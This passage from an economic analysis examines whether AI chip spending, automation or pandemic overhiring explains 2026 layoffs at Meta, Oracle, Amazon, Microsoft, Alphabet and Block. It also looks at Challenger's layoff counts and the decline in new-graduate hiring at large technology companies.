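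Budget competition could still be the explanation despite the cancellation if Meta loosened its budget in other ways, and there is some evidence that it did. In October, Meta said it would shift investment from Reality Labs to AI and create a new class of shares. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reports that these shares will carry no votes, so Meta can raise cash without weakening Zuckerberg's control. His wish to keep control may have helped limit how much he was willing to raise before. But this differs greatly from the situation he described in April, in which more money for computing simply meant less for staff.

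### What Zuckerberg's explanation can prove

Zuckerberg decides how much Meta spends on computing and on people, so if he says that he treats them as competing expenses, that is real evidence that he does. Gale's memo, written a week before the meeting, supports him. The profit promise does too, because it gave executives a reason to look for savings that were trivial next to the cash cost of the chips. A self-imposed spending limit of this kind can reduce hiring even at a company with plenty of credit.

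Zuckerberg's statements are weaker evidence of whether the layoffs would have happened with less chip spending. To show that the spending caused them, one would need to know whether Meta would have kept those 8,000 people if it had planned to spend, say, $70 billion on capex instead of $135 billion. Zuckerberg cut a much larger share of the staff in 2022–23 because he thought the company had become bloated, and by the end of 2025 headcount had climbed most of the way back, so he might have wanted a smaller company in 2026 anyway.

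His denial about AI deserves less weight than his statement about budgets. Employees were already angry about being replaced, so he had an obvious reason to play down automation, and the planning documents contradict him at least in part. Tom's Hardware's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is cutting 8,000 jobs* cites a warning from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. A company can use a chip budget in the same way, because it is easier to tell employees that layoffs will help pay for an ambitious investment than to tell them that it hired too many people.

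The two motives may also have worked together. Meta had many ways to protect its profit and cash, and it used several of them. Chip spending could have created the need to save, and executives who expected AI to do much of the work would have seen payroll as one of the less painful places to cut. If so, Zuckerberg told employees the truth about why Meta wanted to save money but left out why it thought it could manage with fewer of them. This would also fit Meta's decision in May to cancel the November cuts, when its need for savings was growing but its confidence in the agents was not.

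## Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet compared

Meta had plenty of cash when it planned its layoffs, so any limit on its payroll was self-imposed. Oracle, which sells business software and rents out data centres, is a better test of budget competition because its lenders have begun to worry. If a shortage of money makes companies cut staff, Oracle should have cut more deeply than Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, which are richer. It did, with its headcount falling by 13 per cent in the year to May 2026. But the other three fit the pattern less well, and Oracle's accounts suggest that it could have afforded to keep the people who left.

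Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars. Oracle's year ends in May, Microsoft's in June, and Amazon's and Alphabet's in September. Capex plus free cash flow equals cash from operations.

| Company | Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Capex | 8.7 | 6.9 | 21.2 | 55.7 |
| | Free cash flow | 8.5 | 11.8 | −0.4 | −23.7 |
| | Employees | 164,000 | 159,000 | 162,000 | 141,000 |
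| Amazon | Capex | 50.3 | 65.0 | 115.9 | 210.7 |
| | Free cash flow | 21.4 | 47.7 | 14.8 | −42.4 |
| | Employees | 1.50 million | 1.55 million | 1.58 million | 1.58 million (December 2025) |
| Alphabet | Capex | 28.8 | 49.3 | 77.9 | 159.8 |
| | Free cash flow | 77.6 | 55.8 | 73.6 | 19.7 |
| | Employees | 182,000 | 181,000 | 190,000 | 191,000 (December 2025) |
| Microsoft | Capex | 28.1 | 44.5 | 64.6 | 115.9 |
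| | Free cash flow | 59.5 | 74.1 | 71.6 | about 60 (to September) |
| | Employees | 221,000 | 228,000 | 228,000 | 223,000 |

Microsoft's latest free cash flow figure is a rough estimate. It is Fitzgerald's $62 billion total for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, minus the amounts for the other three companies. Meta's amount is estimated at about $25 billion.

### How short of money Oracle is

Oracle spent $1.74 on capex for every dollar its operations brought in during the year to May 2026. Over their latest twelve months, Amazon spent $1.25, Alphabet 89 cents and Microsoft perhaps 70 cents. S&P's credit ratings, from lowest to highest, follow the same order. *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026) lists Oracle at BBB−, Amazon at AA, Alphabet at AA+ and Microsoft at AAA, the highest grade. Anything below BBB− is "junk", which many cautious investors avoid or are not allowed to buy.

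S&P downgraded Oracle to one notch above junk on 9 July 2026. The agency admitted that it had underestimated how much Oracle would need to invest, and it now expected a cash deficit of about $42 billion in the year to May 2027, nearly double its earlier forecast. It also worried about Oracle's dependence on OpenAI, which it estimated accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracted but undelivered business. *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that bond investors priced Oracle's debt closer to junk than S&P rated it.

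Oracle's borrowing had become more expensive before the downgrade. Oracle's annual report (2026) lists $43 billion of notes issued during the year, and their maturity dates suggest that the company sold them in September 2025 and February 2026. The interest rate on its ten-year notes rose from 5.20 per cent in the first sale to 5.70 per cent in the second, and the rate on its forty-year notes rose from 6.10 to 6.85 per cent.

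That increase is ten times the effect that Goldman Sachs estimated for companies in general, but it is too small to explain much. For the trainee in the earlier example, who costs $100,000, it would lower the present value of the later gain only from about $103,100 to $101,600, so Oracle would still profit from the hire. Credit could explain a 13 per cent cut only if Oracle faced, or feared, a limit on how much it could borrow at any reasonable interest rate.

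Oracle showed little sign of such a limit in the year the staff left. Besides the notes, it sold $5 billion of preferred shares and raised another $4.9 billion by selling investments, mainly its stake in the chip designer Ampere. As a result, its cash and securities almost tripled, from $11.2 billion to $31.9 billion, despite the record capital spending.

Oracle has since relied more on shareholders and customers. It sold $20 billion of new common stock between June and August 2026 (Oracle, 2026). Some customers also pay for chips in advance or supply their own, under contracts that Oracle says cover $75 billion of such hardware. This is why two figures circulate for Oracle's capex in the year to May 2027. Total spending should reach $90–95 billion, but Oracle expects to pay no more than $70 billion itself after customers' prepayments, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*.

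The prepayments also make Oracle's latest cash flow look healthier than it is. Operations brought in a record $23 billion in the quarter to August, and free cash flow was only minus $5 billion. Customers' prepayments probably supplied about $10 billion of the operating cash, since capex was $28 billion before prepayments and $18 billion after them. Oracle still has to provide the computing those customers have paid for.

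### What Oracle saved by shrinking

Oracle's headcount fell by 21,000, which is a net figure, not a count of layoffs. But Oracle spent $1.8 billion on restructuring in the year, six times as much as the year before, so layoffs clearly played a large part.

Almost two-thirds of Oracle's employees work outside the United States, so they probably cost much less on average than Meta's. At an assumed $150,000 each, employing 21,000 fewer people saves Oracle about $3.2 billion a year. That equals 6 per cent of its capex for the year, or 13 per cent of its cash shortfall.

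As at Meta, the payroll saving is much larger when compared with the yearly costs of the building programme. Oracle's depreciation rose by $3.8 billion in the year and its interest costs by $1 billion, so the saving would offset about two-thirds of the combined increase. If Oracle's executives were trying to protect reported profit, lower staff costs would have helped considerably. Operating profit rose by 17 per cent, to $20.6 billion, even after the restructuring charge.

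However, Oracle had not yet made most of the saving. Salaries make up the largest share of costs in services, sales and marketing, research and development, and administration. Together, these cost Oracle $24.8 billion, almost exactly the same as a year earlier. Many of the 21,000 may have left late in the year, or higher pay for the remaining staff may have offset some of the saving.

Oracle also paid its shareholders $5.8 billion in dividends, $1 billion more than in the previous year and nearly twice the estimated payroll saving. Companies are reluctant to cut dividends because investors treat a cut as a sign of distress, so Oracle's executives may never have considered one. Even so, when a company pays out more in dividends while dismissing staff, its executives are choosing who bears the cost of the investment, and a shortage of money for salaries can't fully explain the dismissals.

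### The reasons Oracle gave

The Jerusalem Post's *AI bet goes awry* states that Oracle laid off about 13 per cent of its staff to fund a $300 billion computing contract with OpenAI. In its own account of its restructuring plan, Oracle says the plan is meant to improve efficiency and support its cloud business, and does not give funding the contract as a reason. Oracle adds that spending on cloud infrastructure, among other things, offset some of the savings.

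Oracle used very similar wording for restructuring plans several years ago, well before its capex rose sharply. So although this sentence sounds like budget competition, it is weak evidence of the motive in 2026. The wording does show that Oracle has long moved money from older products to newer ones, which could have reduced some teams even without an AI boom.

A different passage supports automation as a cause. In its list of business risks, Oracle wrote that using AI across its operations had "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". Stan (2026), in *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, SEC filing blames AI*, read this as an explicit statement of the cause. Oracle did admit that AI contributed, but it gave no number, and the same paragraph mentions changes in management, product and strategy, as well as poor performance. The passage would be true whether AI accounted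 for 1,000 of the lost jobs or 15,000.

Oracle's spending figures offer at most modest support for the idea that automation caused the job cuts. The company spent 4 per cent more than the year before on research and development, where most of its programmers presumably work, and 4 per cent less on sales and marketing. If AI coding tools had been the main reason for the cuts, one might expect the opposite. But pay for AI specialists may have pushed up research costs even as the number of programmers fell.

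Offshoring does not explain much of the change either. Oracle says it recruits in countries where skilled people cost less, but its headcount fell both in the United States, from about 58,000 to 49,000, and abroad, from about 104,000 to 92,000. The American share of its staff fell by only one percentage point.

### What companies do when lenders pull back

Economists have good evidence that a shortage of credit can reduce employment, though most of it comes from companies unlike these four. In *The Employment Effects of Credit Market Disruptions*, Gabriel Chodorow-Reich (2014) studied about 2,000 American companies after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. Companies tend to borrow repeatedly from the same banks, and the crisis hurt some banks much more than others, for reasons that could be unrelated to the companies they lent to. This let him separate the effect of credit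 from the effect of weak sales.

Clients of the weaker banks found it harder to borrow, paid more when they did, and cut more jobs. Over the following year, employment fell by four to five percentage points more at clients of the least healthy tenth of lenders than at clients of the healthiest tenth. Chodorow-Reich attributed between a third and a half of the job losses at the small and medium-sized companies in his sample to the loss of credit. He could not detect an effect at the largest companies.

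Large companies are also vulnerable when the bond market closes. *Financial Frictions and Employment during the Great Depression* (Efraim Benmelech, Carola Frydman and Dimitris Papanikolaou, 2019) compared large industrial companies by how much debt happened to fall due in the early 1930s, when selling new bonds was almost impossible. Companies that needed to replace more debt cut more jobs. The lack of credit may have caused 10 to 33 per cent of the fall in employment at large companies between 1928 and 1933.

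Oracle is far larger than the companies for which Chodorow-Reich found an effect, and it sold $43 billion of bonds in the same year it cut its staff, which no company could have done in 1932. Neither study gives reason to expect a 13 per cent cut at such a company. Both also examined shortages that came from outside the companies, whereas Oracle's executives chose the investment that left the company short of money, and they may have chosen a smaller staff as part of the same plan. A correlation between Oracle's capex and its headcount therefore can't be used to determine what would have happened if it had wanted the same staff but built less.

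The downgrade might change this. It came after the 21,000 had left, so it cannot have caused those departures, although fear of a downgrade might have. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Oracle plans more layoffs* described a report that Oracle was preparing further cuts, with some teams set to lose more than a tenth of their members. By then Oracle had spent most of a $2.1 billion restructuring budget. Budget competition predicts layoffs soon after a downgrade, but Oracle had already been laying people off for months before this one.

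### Amazon cut staff before its cash ran out

Amazon has the second-weakest cash position and also made large cuts, but the order of events does not fit a simple shortage of money. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025) reported that Amazon confirmed 14,000 corporate layoffs in October 2025 and recorded a $1.8 billion charge for job cuts. In January 2026 it announced about 16,000 more. The two rounds totalled roughly 9 per cent of its office staff of about 350,000, but a much smaller share of its total headcount, which is mostly warehouse and delivery workers.

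Amazon's free cash flow was still positive when it announced the first round of layoffs. The twelve-month figure had fallen from $47.7 billion to $14.8 billion in a year, so executives could see the trend, but operations were bringing in more cash than ever. Free cash flow turned sharply negative only in 2026. In February, days after the second round of layoffs, Amazon announced plans for about $200 billion of capex, and in July it raised the figure to $220 billion, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. The executives who approved the January layoffs must have known roughly how much Amazon was about to spend.

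Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that the layoffs were not really about money or, at least for the moment, about AI. He blamed Amazon's culture, saying that years of fast growth had left it with too many people and too many layers of management. Beth Galetti, the head of personnel, also cited bureaucracy, but added that Amazon was moving resources to its biggest bets. AI was the most obvious of those. Jassy had told staff in June that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years.

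These explanations are compatible, and Jassy had good reasons to prefer the one about culture, which worried investors less than a shortage of cash and employees less than automation. But Amazon's accounts give his explanation some support. If the 30,000 people cost $250,000 each a year (another assumption), their departure saves $7.5 billion a year, enough to pay for about twelve days of Amazon's planned 2026 capex. Amazon also did not need the saving to protect its profit, whereas Meta arguably did. Amazon's operating margin reached 13.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the highest it has reported.

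### Microsoft's fall in headcount began with old layoffs

Microsoft is the richest of the four and should have had the least need to cut jobs. Its operating profit rose by 18 per cent to $40.6 billion in the quarter to June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), yet it ended the quarter with 5,000 fewer employees than a year earlier.

Much of that fall comes from the roughly 9,000 layoffs Microsoft announced in early July 2025, at the start of its financial year and too late to affect the June 2025 headcount. Since the total fell by only 5,000, Microsoft must have added a net 4,000 or so people over the rest of the year, and more if many employees accepted its retirement offer. Microsoft decided on the layoffs when it had over $70 billion of annual free cash flow, so the fall was not a response to tighter finances in 2026.

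Microsoft said in 2025 that it wanted fewer layers of management and needed to adapt to a changing market. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, told staff that July that overall headcount was roughly unchanged, because the company had been hiring as well as laying people off. That is hard to reconcile with chip spending taking money from a fixed payroll budget. It fits better with a company changing which people it employed, though this could be just as bad for a graduate whose skills it no longer wanted.

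Microsoft cut jobs in its Xbox games division in July 2026, after the June headcount, so these cuts did not contribute to the 5,000. If chip spending were competing with payroll for the same budget, a games division would be a likely place to save, because a company can postpone a game. But poor results at Xbox would also be a reason to cut jobs there, however much Microsoft was spending on chips.

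### Alphabet grew while it built

In January 2023 Alphabet laid off 12,000 people, even though its capex was low and its free cash flow was among the highest of any company. It was undoing its pandemic hiring. The following year its new finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said Alphabet would keep looking for savings, including by limiting headcount growth, according to FXStreet (2024). Alphabet then employed about 181,000 people, 1 per cent fewer than a year earlier.

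After its 2023 layoffs, Alphabet's staff grew along with its capex. By the end of 2025 it employed about 191,000 people, slightly more than before the layoffs. Budget competition between capex and payroll allows for both to grow as long as cash is ample.

Kataria (2026) reported in *Alphabet postQ* that heavy AI spending pushed Alphabet's free cash flow below zero in the second quarter of 2026. Figures compiled by Rijo imply that it was still about $4.3 billion over the first half of the year, because the first quarter's surplus was larger than the second quarter's shortfall. The third quarter was worse than the second. Alphabet's staff growth up to December 2025 came before these shortfalls, so we can't infer from it how the company behaves when capex exceeds the cash coming in. Its hiring in late 2026 and 2027 will be a better test.

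Alphabet has so far funded its AI chip spending without relying on layoffs. In the third quarter of 2026, it bought back no shares and sold new ones. It had spent $62 billion on buybacks in 2024, or about $340,000 per employee, so stopping them freed more money than any plausible round of layoffs could have saved.

Oracle and Amazon could save little by cutting buybacks. Oracle had already reduced its buybacks to $600 million in the year to May 2025, so cutting them to $95 million saved very little. Amazon had bought back no shares since 2022 and pays no dividend. This may be why both companies turned to payroll, but having another source of money does not always protect employees. Meta stopped much larger buybacks and still laid off a tenth of its staff.

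### How much four companies can prove

Oracle has the weakest finances of the four companies and made the deepest cut, as budget competition predicts. But the weakest company would have a one-in-four chance of making the deepest cut even if layoffs had nothing to do with money. Oracle also differs from the others in ways that might matter more. It has many older products, and an unusually large part of its future depends on one customer. Its executives may also believe more strongly than their rivals that a software company can use AI to operate with fewer people.

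Four companies are too few to measure the effect of capex on employment, but enough to disprove some sweeping claims. Alphabet's workforce grew in 2025 while its chip spending rose rapidly, so such spending does not always shrink a company. Microsoft and Amazon laid off thousands of people when they had cash to spare, so layoffs at a heavy spender are not in themselves evidence that chips displaced staff. None of the four publishes its headcount by age or seniority, so even a clear link between capex and total employment would not show whether new graduates were most affected.

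Computing takes up a far larger share of spending at OpenAI and Anthropic than at these four companies. S&P's estimate implies that OpenAI has committed roughly $320 billion to Oracle alone. Despite their large computing bills and heavy use of AI in their own work, both OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding staff. Anthropic, for example, said in September 2025 that it would triple its workforce outside the United States that year.

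The two developers' revenue has grown very quickly, which makes an extra employee more valuable, and investors have been willing to pay for both chips and salaries. In the earlier model, this means the spending limit *B* has kept rising. A mature company can't count on a rising limit, so the two developers provide little evidence of what Oracle would do with a fixed budget. The comparison would be more informative if investors became less generous, because OpenAI would then have to choose between staff and computing. If it bought less computing, Oracle would lose revenue it needs to repay its debts.

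## Block and other companies that blamed AI for job cuts

On 26 February 2026 Block, the American payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. That was a far larger share than Meta or Oracle cut that year, although Block has no data-centre programme on the scale of theirs. Jack Dorsey, Block's co-founder and chief executive, said AI had changed how many people a company needs. If he was right, automation can shrink a technology company even when spending on chips takes little money away from salaries. But Block had also hired too many people during the pandemic, which gave it a reason unrelated to AI to cut jobs.

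### Dorsey's case for a smaller company

In a memo to staff about the job cuts, quoted in Fox 5 New York's *Block layoffs* (2026), Dorsey wrote that AI tools and smaller teams with fewer layers were changing what it meant to run a company. "We're not making this decision because we're in trouble," he wrote. On Block's earnings call the same day, he predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

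Block was not short of money. Its gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of what it sells) rose by 17 per cent in 2025, to $10.36 billion, and it spent $2.3 billion buying back shares. The layoffs should save $800–900 million a year, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, so a smaller buyback could easily have paid for the staff it laid off.

Block's saving from job cuts is much larger relative to its profit than Meta's was relative to its chip bill. Block forecast that its adjusted operating profit would rise 54 per cent in 2026, to $3.2 billion, an increase of about $1.1 billion. Even if only three-quarters of the yearly saving arrived in 2026, it would account for more than half of that increase.

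Block argued that AI made the cuts possible, telling investors that each engineer was shipping over 40 per cent more code than in September. Amrita Ahuja, its finance and operating chief, told Estrada (2026), in *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*, that the company had used its own AI agent, goose, for about 18 months. She said a risk model that once took a full quarter to build had taken a fraction of that time.

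A 40 per cent gain is too small to explain the layoffs by itself. If every engineer writes 1.4 times as much code, Block can produce the same amount with 29 per cent fewer engineers. But it cut the whole company by about 40 per cent, including people who write no code. More code also doesn't always mean more finished work. At Meta, changes to internal code rose about six times as fast as changes that reached users. Dorsey told investors that the tools were improving every week, so he was probably cutting partly for gains he expected later.

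### How much overhiring explains

Block's staff grew from 3,900 in December 2019 to 12,500 in December 2022, according to a count cited by The Decoder. It reached about 13,000 in late 2023, when Dorsey told employees that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue", Fortune (2024) reported. Block then capped its staff at 12,000. It laid off about 1,000 people in January 2024 and 931 more in March 2025.

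Another round of job cuts was already under way at Block when Dorsey made his announcement. *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported on 7 February that the company had warned hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs during annual performance reviews.

The technology writer Om Malik (2026) saw AI as a cover story for the job cuts and called Block a "poster child" for the overhiring and loose spending common among mid-sized technology companies. Dorsey admitted on X that he had overhired by building separate organisations for Square and Cash App, but said he had corrected this in 2024.

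Ahuja told the sceptics to "look at the data". In 2019 Block earned about $500,000 of gross profit per employee. That figure hardly changed while the company grew to 13,000 people, then rose to $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. At the 2019 rate, Block's 2025 gross profit would have supported about 20,000 employees, twice as many as it had. Ahuja also cited a target of about $2 million for 2026, but that is much weaker evidence, because dividing the forecast gross profit of $12.2 billion by 6,000 people instead of 10,000 raises the figure whatever the reason for the layoffs.

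Gross profit per employee is an imperfect test of overstaffing. Block had expanded quickly into lending, and the value of its new consumer loans rose by 50 per cent in 2025. Lending can grow without many extra staff, and Block deducts loan losses only after calculating gross profit. Much of the improvement also came too early to be due to AI. Gross profit per employee had already risen by half in 2024, and Block began using goose only around September of that year.

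Overhiring explains Block's job cuts in 2024 and 2025 better than it explains the 40 per cent cut in 2026, when the company was already about a fifth smaller than at its peak. But the way Dorsey decided on the 2026 cut makes it hard to separate the effects of overhiring and AI. According to Burleigh (2026), he worked out the "minimal number of people" the company needed, and the decision came to a head in December 2025. That method would rule out both jobs that AI can now do and jobs the company never needed.

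### What happened at Block afterwards

Block's shares rose almost 17 per cent the day after the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported. Block had announced strong results and a higher profit forecast along with the layoffs, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the AI explanation.

Within a few weeks Block rehired about four of the 4,000 people it had dismissed, too few to suggest that it had reconsidered the cuts. One of them said that managers had blamed a "clerical error", according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). Adams (2026) reported in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* that Dorsey said in August that Block was developing and releasing products faster than before.

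On 4 November Block cut jobs again, this time in customer operations, risk and training. In February Dorsey had defended making a single large cut, saying that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. Block has not disclosed how many people lost their jobs in November. In its notice to staff, Block mentioned "better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not name AI, according to Baller Alert, citing Business Insider.

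Block's business has kept growing, with third-quarter gross profit up 22 per cent from a year earlier. dpa-AFX's *Block Inc. Q3 Profit Rises* (2026) puts net profit at $566 million. Block could evidently manage without those 4,000 people, at least for a few quarters, but these results don't show whether AI took over their work or there was too little work for them in the first place.

### What companies mean when they cite AI

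Dorsey's prediction that most companies would soon follow has not come true so far. *Barclays is latest to redirect spending toward AI* (Chapman, 2026) lists companies whose job cuts the Associated Press (AP) links to AI spending, and none of the others comes close to Block's 40 per cent. The British bank Barclays plans to cut 5,000 jobs, about 5 per cent of its workforce. The American supermarket chain Kroger will lay off 3,000 office staff over three years, less than 1 per cent of its 409,000 employees.

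Neither Barclays nor Kroger said it needed the money for AI. Barclays cited a simpler organisation and efficiency "driven by AI". About 60 per cent of its cuts will fall on support functions, which include software developers. Kroger's chief executive, Greg Foran, wrote about adopting technology and removing duplicate work. He also wanted to look at "where work is best fit to be done", which could mean moving jobs to cheaper places as well as automating them.

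The software company Atlassian said in March that cutting 1,600 jobs would "self-fund further investment in AI", according to a Financial Times article that The Irish Times (2026) republished.

An employer that cites AI may therefore be cutting jobs because AI now does some of the work, or because the employer would rather spend the money on AI. It may also cite AI because that sounds better than blaming weak sales or past mistakes. Several of these reasons can apply at once. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency trading platform, blamed AI for only part of its 14 per cent staff cut.

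Later hiring sometimes helps to identify the real reason for job cuts. The Swedish payments company Klarna resumed recruiting customer service staff in 2025, after its chief executive admitted that it had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs. Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers when its AI quality-control tools fell short. A company that has to refill jobs it cut probably did try to automate them and misjudged the technology, since a company that had merely overhired would not need the people back. However, Bussewitz (2026) writes in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* that it is hard to know how common such reversals are.

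### What Challenger counts

Most news reports about AI layoffs rely on a monthly count of announced job cuts from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The firm records the reason each employer gives for its cuts but does not check whether it is true. The latest figures come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

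| | November 2026 | January–November 2026 | Change from January–November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 75,321 | 692,510 | −41% |
| Cuts attributed to AI | 20,992 | 142,393 | +160% |
| Cuts by technology companies | 6,949 | 178,450 | +16% |
| Announced hiring plans | 22,884 | 678,188 | +36% |

Employers attributed 28 per cent of November's job cuts to AI, and 21 per cent of job cuts so far this year. The share was under 5 per cent in the same months of 2025.

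Technology companies announced more job cuts than in 2025, despite the 41 per cent fall in total cuts. More than half of that fall came from government, where announced cuts fell by 92 per cent, to 23,794, which implies a drop of about 270,000. Cuts at retailers and warehouses also fell steeply. The technology total probably leaves out Block, since Challenger counts financial technology separately. Cuts in that category rose by 254 per cent, to 15,034.

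The rise in hiring plans is also a poor guide to technology jobs, because seasonal work makes up about 72 per cent of the plans. Most of that seasonal work comes from a few large employers. In November, for example, the US Postal Service and the delivery company DHL together accounted for 17,000 seasonal jobs.

The numbers of job cuts attributed to AI also vary too much from month to month to track the technology. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, reported that employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May, fewer than 9,000 in August, September and October combined, and almost 21,000 in November. The monthly figure fell about thirtyfold between May and October, to 1,265, but AI's ability to replace people did not fall that much. The total depends heavily on whether a few large employers announce cuts.

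November's increase may be due largely to Procter & Gamble, which said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30 per cent by 2030 and named AI among the reasons. Challenger recorded 16,807 cuts at consumer-products companies and 15,790 in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters. If the company's plan accounts for most of both numbers, as seems likely, much of November's AI total consists of jobs that may last several more years.

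Challenger's count also leaves out layoffs that employers don't announce. US information companies made about 48,000 layoffs and discharges in October 2025, by the official count cited earlier. Challenger's technology total averaged about 14,000 a month in the first 11 months of that year. The two measures cover different companies, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many layoffs are never announced.

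### The case that AI is an excuse

By July 2026 technology companies had announced almost 140,000 job cuts for the year, more than a third of the US total. Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft accounted for nearly 50,000, or about 6 per cent of their staff. That percentage is correct only if it excludes Amazon's warehouse and delivery workers. The totals come from a Financial Times analysis, which 叶 (2026) summarises in Chinese in *为AI投资腾资金？*.

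Enrico Moretti, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times that AI is largely an excuse for correcting earlier mistakes. In his view, executives would rather claim that AI has made them more efficient than admit that they hired too many people in the pandemic. Rishi Jaluria, an analyst at the bank RBC, said that companies were both undoing their excess hiring and freeing money for AI. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, has seen no compelling evidence that these companies are automating much work. He thinks many of the announcements are meant to "impress" investors.

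Moretti's argument fits Block's history well, but not every company that now blames AI. Many technology companies had already made large cuts in 2022 and 2023, so he needs to explain why they still had too many people three years later. Meta may have had too many because its headcount had climbed most of the way back by then. His argument is also about technology companies, but insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November 2026, their highest monthly total on record, and Allstate, one of the largest insurers, cited AI as a factor. Explaining those cuts in the same way would require evidence of a pandemic hiring boom at insurers.

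AI is a poor excuse to offer employees who already fear being replaced, and if it were always the easiest one, more of the largest companies would probably use it. Amazon and Microsoft have said that AI was not the deciding factor in their layoffs, and Zuckerberg denied that employees' use of AI tools drove Meta's.

Some companies may be replacing staff with AI, but the effect is not yet large enough to show in economy-wide figures. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that the data do not show AI replacing workers en masse. Executives at American and European companies expected AI to reduce headcount by only 0.7 per cent over three years, according to a survey cited by the Financial Times.

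### Do investors reward these announcements?

Frey's explanation depends on executives expecting investors to approve. The jump in Block's share price in February gives some support for this. In *Laying off workers because of AI is more of a fashionable excuse*, O'Brien (2025) quotes Bryan Hayes, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, who said that Microsoft's layoffs had improved the outlook for its profit margin.

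Block seems to have been an exception. The Financial Times found that fewer than half of the announcements in the past year lifted a company's share price the next day. Over the following 30 trading days, about six weeks, companies that cited AI trailed the technology-heavy Nasdaq index by almost 10 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for companies that gave other reasons for layoffs.

Mentioning AI did not necessarily cost a company 6 per cent of its value. Many of the layoffs were at software companies whose shares had already fallen sharply in an AI-driven sell-off and might have kept falling whatever reason the companies gave. Companies that lay people off are often already in difficulty, which could explain why even those that did not mention AI fell behind the index.

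The analysis is still good evidence that investors do not reliably reward AI layoffs. It is weaker evidence against Frey's argument, because executives can try to impress investors and fail, and because Block's 17 per cent rise is much easier to remember than a slow decline over six weeks.

### Why layoff counts miss entry-level hiring

A company can stop recruiting graduates without announcing any layoffs. A company with 10,000 employees might lose 1,000 a year to resignation and retirement, and normally replace them with 600 experienced people and 400 graduates. If it stops hiring graduates, it will shrink by 4 per cent in a year and offer 400 fewer first jobs, but Challenger will record no job cuts. If it instead dismisses 400 middle managers and hires 400 extra graduates, Challenger's total will rise by 400 even though entry-level hiring has doubled.

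Layoff counts leave out vacancies that companies decide not to fill. Snap, which owns Snapchat, said in April that it would lay off about 1,000 people and leave another 300 posts unfilled, while Meta closed 6,000 vacancies. Some of those posts might have gone to beginners. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, doubts the big layoff announcements but thinks AI has made it easier for companies to hire less.

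Layoffs can still harm new graduates indirectly by making them compete with experienced people for jobs. One strategist whom Oracle laid off after more than ten years told the Financial Times that the market was "flooded with candidates". The job site Indeed found in July 2025 that technology hiring had weakened most for entry-level jobs, and that people with at least five years' experience were doing better. A company with plenty of experienced applicants has less reason to train a beginner, whether those applicants were laid off because of AI, chip spending or overhiring.

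## New-graduate hiring at large technology companies

Twelve large American technology companies now hire about 65 per cent fewer new graduates than in 2019, according to SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026). Their total hiring has fallen by only 25 per cent, and their hiring of engineers by 11 per cent. The 12 are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix, Nvidia, Tesla, Uber, Airbnb, Block and Stripe. Most of the fall in graduate hiring seems to have come before the steepest rise in chip spending, so chip spending probably explains no more than part of it.

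### How SignalFire counts graduates

SignalFire, a venture capital firm without access to these companies' personnel files, infers hiring from a database that tracks more than 650 million people and 80 million organisations. The database relies at least partly on LinkedIn profiles, where people list their own jobs and dates. A new job at Meta on someone's profile, for example, suggests a hire, and the earlier entries show how much experience the person had. CIO Dive reported that the 65 per cent figure covers people with less than one year of experience.

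Some people update their profiles late or enter the wrong dates, and a graduate who lists a year of internships might not be counted as entry-level. But such errors distort the trend only if they have become more or less common since 2019, and their frequency would have to change enormously to produce a fall of 65 per cent.

Measuring from 2019 doesn't exaggerate the decline. Asher Bantock, SignalFire's head of research, said in IT Brew's *‘AI code apocalypse’ hasn’t hit engineers as hard* that 2019 was the last typical period before the pandemic. Total hiring at the 12 companies peaked in 2022 at 63 per cent above the 2019 level and has since fallen by 54 per cent.

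Changes in the kinds of staff the companies recruit don't explain the fall in graduate hiring either. Since 2019 the companies have cut hiring by 48 per cent in design, 39 per cent in product management and 36 per cent in marketing. Graduate hiring fell by more than any of these, so graduates' share of hires must have fallen within at least some professions.

### Most of the fall came before 2025

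SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) found that the 15 largest technology companies hired 25 per cent fewer new graduates in 2024 than in 2023, and over 50 per cent fewer than in 2019. New graduates made up 7 per cent of their hires, down from 15 per cent before the pandemic, according to Fortune (2025).

| Period | New-graduate hires (2019 = 100) | New graduates' share of all hires |
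|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 100 | 15% |
| 2023 | below 67 | |
| 2024 | below 50 | 7% |
| Latest 12 months in the 2026 report | about 35 | about 7% |

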